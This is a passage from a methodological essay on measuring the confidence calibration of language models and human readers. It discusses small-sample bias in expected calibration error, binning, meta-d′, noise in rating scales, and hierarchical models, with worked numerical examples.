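A perfectly calibrated person who gives 40 answers, ten at each of the confidence levels 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, has an expected ECE of about 0.10. That is almost the same as the 0.104 that Steyvers and colleagues report for GPT-3.5's internal confidence. With 400 answers split the same way, the expected ECE would be about 0.03.

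Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem in simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. *The Confidence Trap: Gender Bias and Predictive Certainty in LLMs* (2026), a paper unrelated to the HotHardware article, shows it in real data. The average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 items and 0.240 in samples of 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The samples of 500 came from a pool of only 771 items, so they overlapped heavily and varied less than independent samples would.

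Binning can also hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.65 and are right 75% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and are right 65% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin's error is zero, although every confidence value is off by 10 percentage points. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

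Steyvers and colleagues argue that underestimation shouldn't matter much because they are interested in differences between ECEs. That holds only if both ECEs are off by similar amounts. Chance errors inflate the ECE of a well-calibrated source more than that of a badly calibrated one, whose bins already show large differences between confidence and accuracy. If 350 answers are spread evenly over eight bins from 0.2 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05. This bias is too small to explain GPT-3.5's calibration gap of 0.16, but it could easily matter for the 0.02 gap in the trivia experiment.

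Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers and two less biased estimators. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the bias. The sweep estimator uses as many bins as it can without accuracy falling from any bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts the sweep estimator because ordinary ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the debiased estimator for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. The debiased score can fall slightly below zero, which is harmless if researchers leave negative values unchanged.

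If bins hold equal numbers of ratings, a boundary may split identical ratings, because many people choose 50%, 80% or 100%. Researchers can instead keep identical ratings in the same bin. They can also simulate a perfectly calibrated person who gives the same ratings, and report the simulated expected calibration error (ECE) beside the observed one to show how much of the observed error could be due to chance.

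### Rating scales and random error

A five-point confidence rating can't be reliably converted to a probability, because one person's 4 may mean 70% and another's 90%. The choice of conversion also changes the measured overconfidence. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw no uncertainty display gave the AI an average confidence of 3.58. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, this is 64%, which is 14 points above the AI's 50% accuracy. Dividing by 5 instead gives 72%, which is 22 points above. Five-point ratings can still be used to calculate AUC, which depends only on their order, and to compare groups that used the same scale.

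Percentages have a different problem, because people don't always give the same rating to the same degree of belief. Suppose a person with perfectly calibrated beliefs thinks half the answers have a 60% chance of being right and the other half an 80% chance, but each rating she gives is randomly 10 points too high or too low.

| Rating | Share of answers | Accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
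| 50% | 25% | 60% | 10 points underconfident |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | None |
| 90% | 25% | 80% | 10 points overconfident |

A person whose average confidence rating equals her accuracy can still seem overconfident when she is most sure and underconfident when she is least sure, because of regression to the mean. A very high rating is more likely to contain a positive error, so the belief behind it is usually less extreme.

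Asking people to rate their confidence in some answers twice can show whether apparent overconfidence comes from random variation in their ratings. The researcher groups the answers by the first rating, then compares each group's accuracy with the average of its second ratings. For example, if answers first rated at 90% average 80% the second time, and 80% of them are correct, random variation explains the apparent overconfidence. The two ratings need to be far enough apart that people don't remember the first. The method works less well near 100%, where ratings can be too low but not too high.

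Random error also lowers discrimination. The AUC is 0.62 for the woman's beliefs but 0.59 for her ratings. Token probabilities don't contain this kind of error, so part of the discrimination gap may come from how people use the scale rather than from what they failed to notice. The Irvine experiment with GPT-3.5's default explanations collected nearly five ratings per question. Averaging the ratings for each question would reduce the noise and show how much readers as a group can learn from the text, though each reader still has to act on their own judgement.

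### Discrimination, difficulty and meta-d′

AUC is generally higher on easier tasks, even if people are no better at judging their own answers. Signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence, explains why. On a two-option task, $d'$ is the distance between the evidence for the two options, in standard deviations. An unbiased person's accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, and their confidence is based on the strength of the same evidence. If they use that evidence perfectly, a $d'$ of 1 gives an accuracy of 69% and an AUC of 0.66, while a $d'$ of 2 gives an accuracy of 84% and an AUC of 0.80.

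*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends using meta-$d'$ to correct for the effect of accuracy on AUC. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio, the share of the available evidence that the ratings use. Someone who is right 84% of the time and has an AUC of 0.66 has a meta-$d'$ of 1 and an M-ratio of 0.5. Someone with the same AUC who is right 69% of the time has an M-ratio of 1.

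Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two other models on three two-option tasks, and every M-ratio was below 1. When the models had to detect whether someone had deleted "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than twice the others', but its lead in M-ratio was too small to be conclusive in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-$d'$ to study how the design of the response scale affects models' confidence.

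The correction isn't perfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on existing data from two-option tasks. AUC rose strongly as tasks became easier, while the M-ratio fell slightly. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021), which analyzed data from 6,912 people, also found that no measure then in use was independent of how well people did the task.

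These measures need more data than most AI experiments collect from each person. In Rahnev's analysis, the correlation between scores from odd- and even-numbered trials averaged 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was only 0.42. Each Irvine participant rated 40 answers, which is enough to estimate a group average but not to rank individuals.

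Meta-$d'$ also doesn't suit the Irvine comparison. It requires a choice between two options followed by a rating of confidence in that choice, but those readers gave only a probability that the AI was right. Cacioli explains that treating correctness as the choice makes $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of ratings and outcomes, so the M-ratio is always close to 1. He replaces it with

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

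where $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. For the ten answers in the first worked example, the result is 0.13 for the model and 0 for the reader. This measure works for any kind of question, but small samples inflate it too. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values many times and subtracting the average score that results.

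The best measure depends on the purpose. The library staff need to know how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on their enquiries, so AUC is the relevant figure, whatever its cause. Meta-$d'$ is more useful for comparing how well different people or models judge their own answers.

### What hierarchical models can and can't fix

Hierarchical models estimate individuals and their group together, and move each noisy individual result towards the group average. Suppose overconfidence averages 10 points and truly varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, while each person's measurement has a standard error of 8. Someone measured at 30 points gets an estimate of

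$$10 + \frac{10^2}{10^2+8^2}\,(30-10) = 22$$

This is a better guess than 30, on average, but it assumes that the person resembles the rest of the group. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* uses a hierarchical version of meta-$d'$ to study whether people who judge their own performance accurately on one task also do so on others. Estimating the relationships between tasks within the model accounts for the noise in each person's scores.

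Hierarchical models can also allow for differences between questions. Villavicencio and colleagues gave each participant and each question its own baseline, but didn't let the effect of a display vary between people or questions, because eight answers per person were too few to estimate that reliably. Their 192 participants produced 1,536 ratings of only eight AI answers. With more participants, they could have measured reactions to those eight answers more precisely, but they still couldn't have shown whether the displays work the same way on other questions. Warren and colleagues had 5,151 participants but only one question on each topic, so a difference between their medical and plant-care results could come from the particular questions. On a fixed budget, researchers who want to generalise beyond their materials will often do better with fewer people and many more questions.
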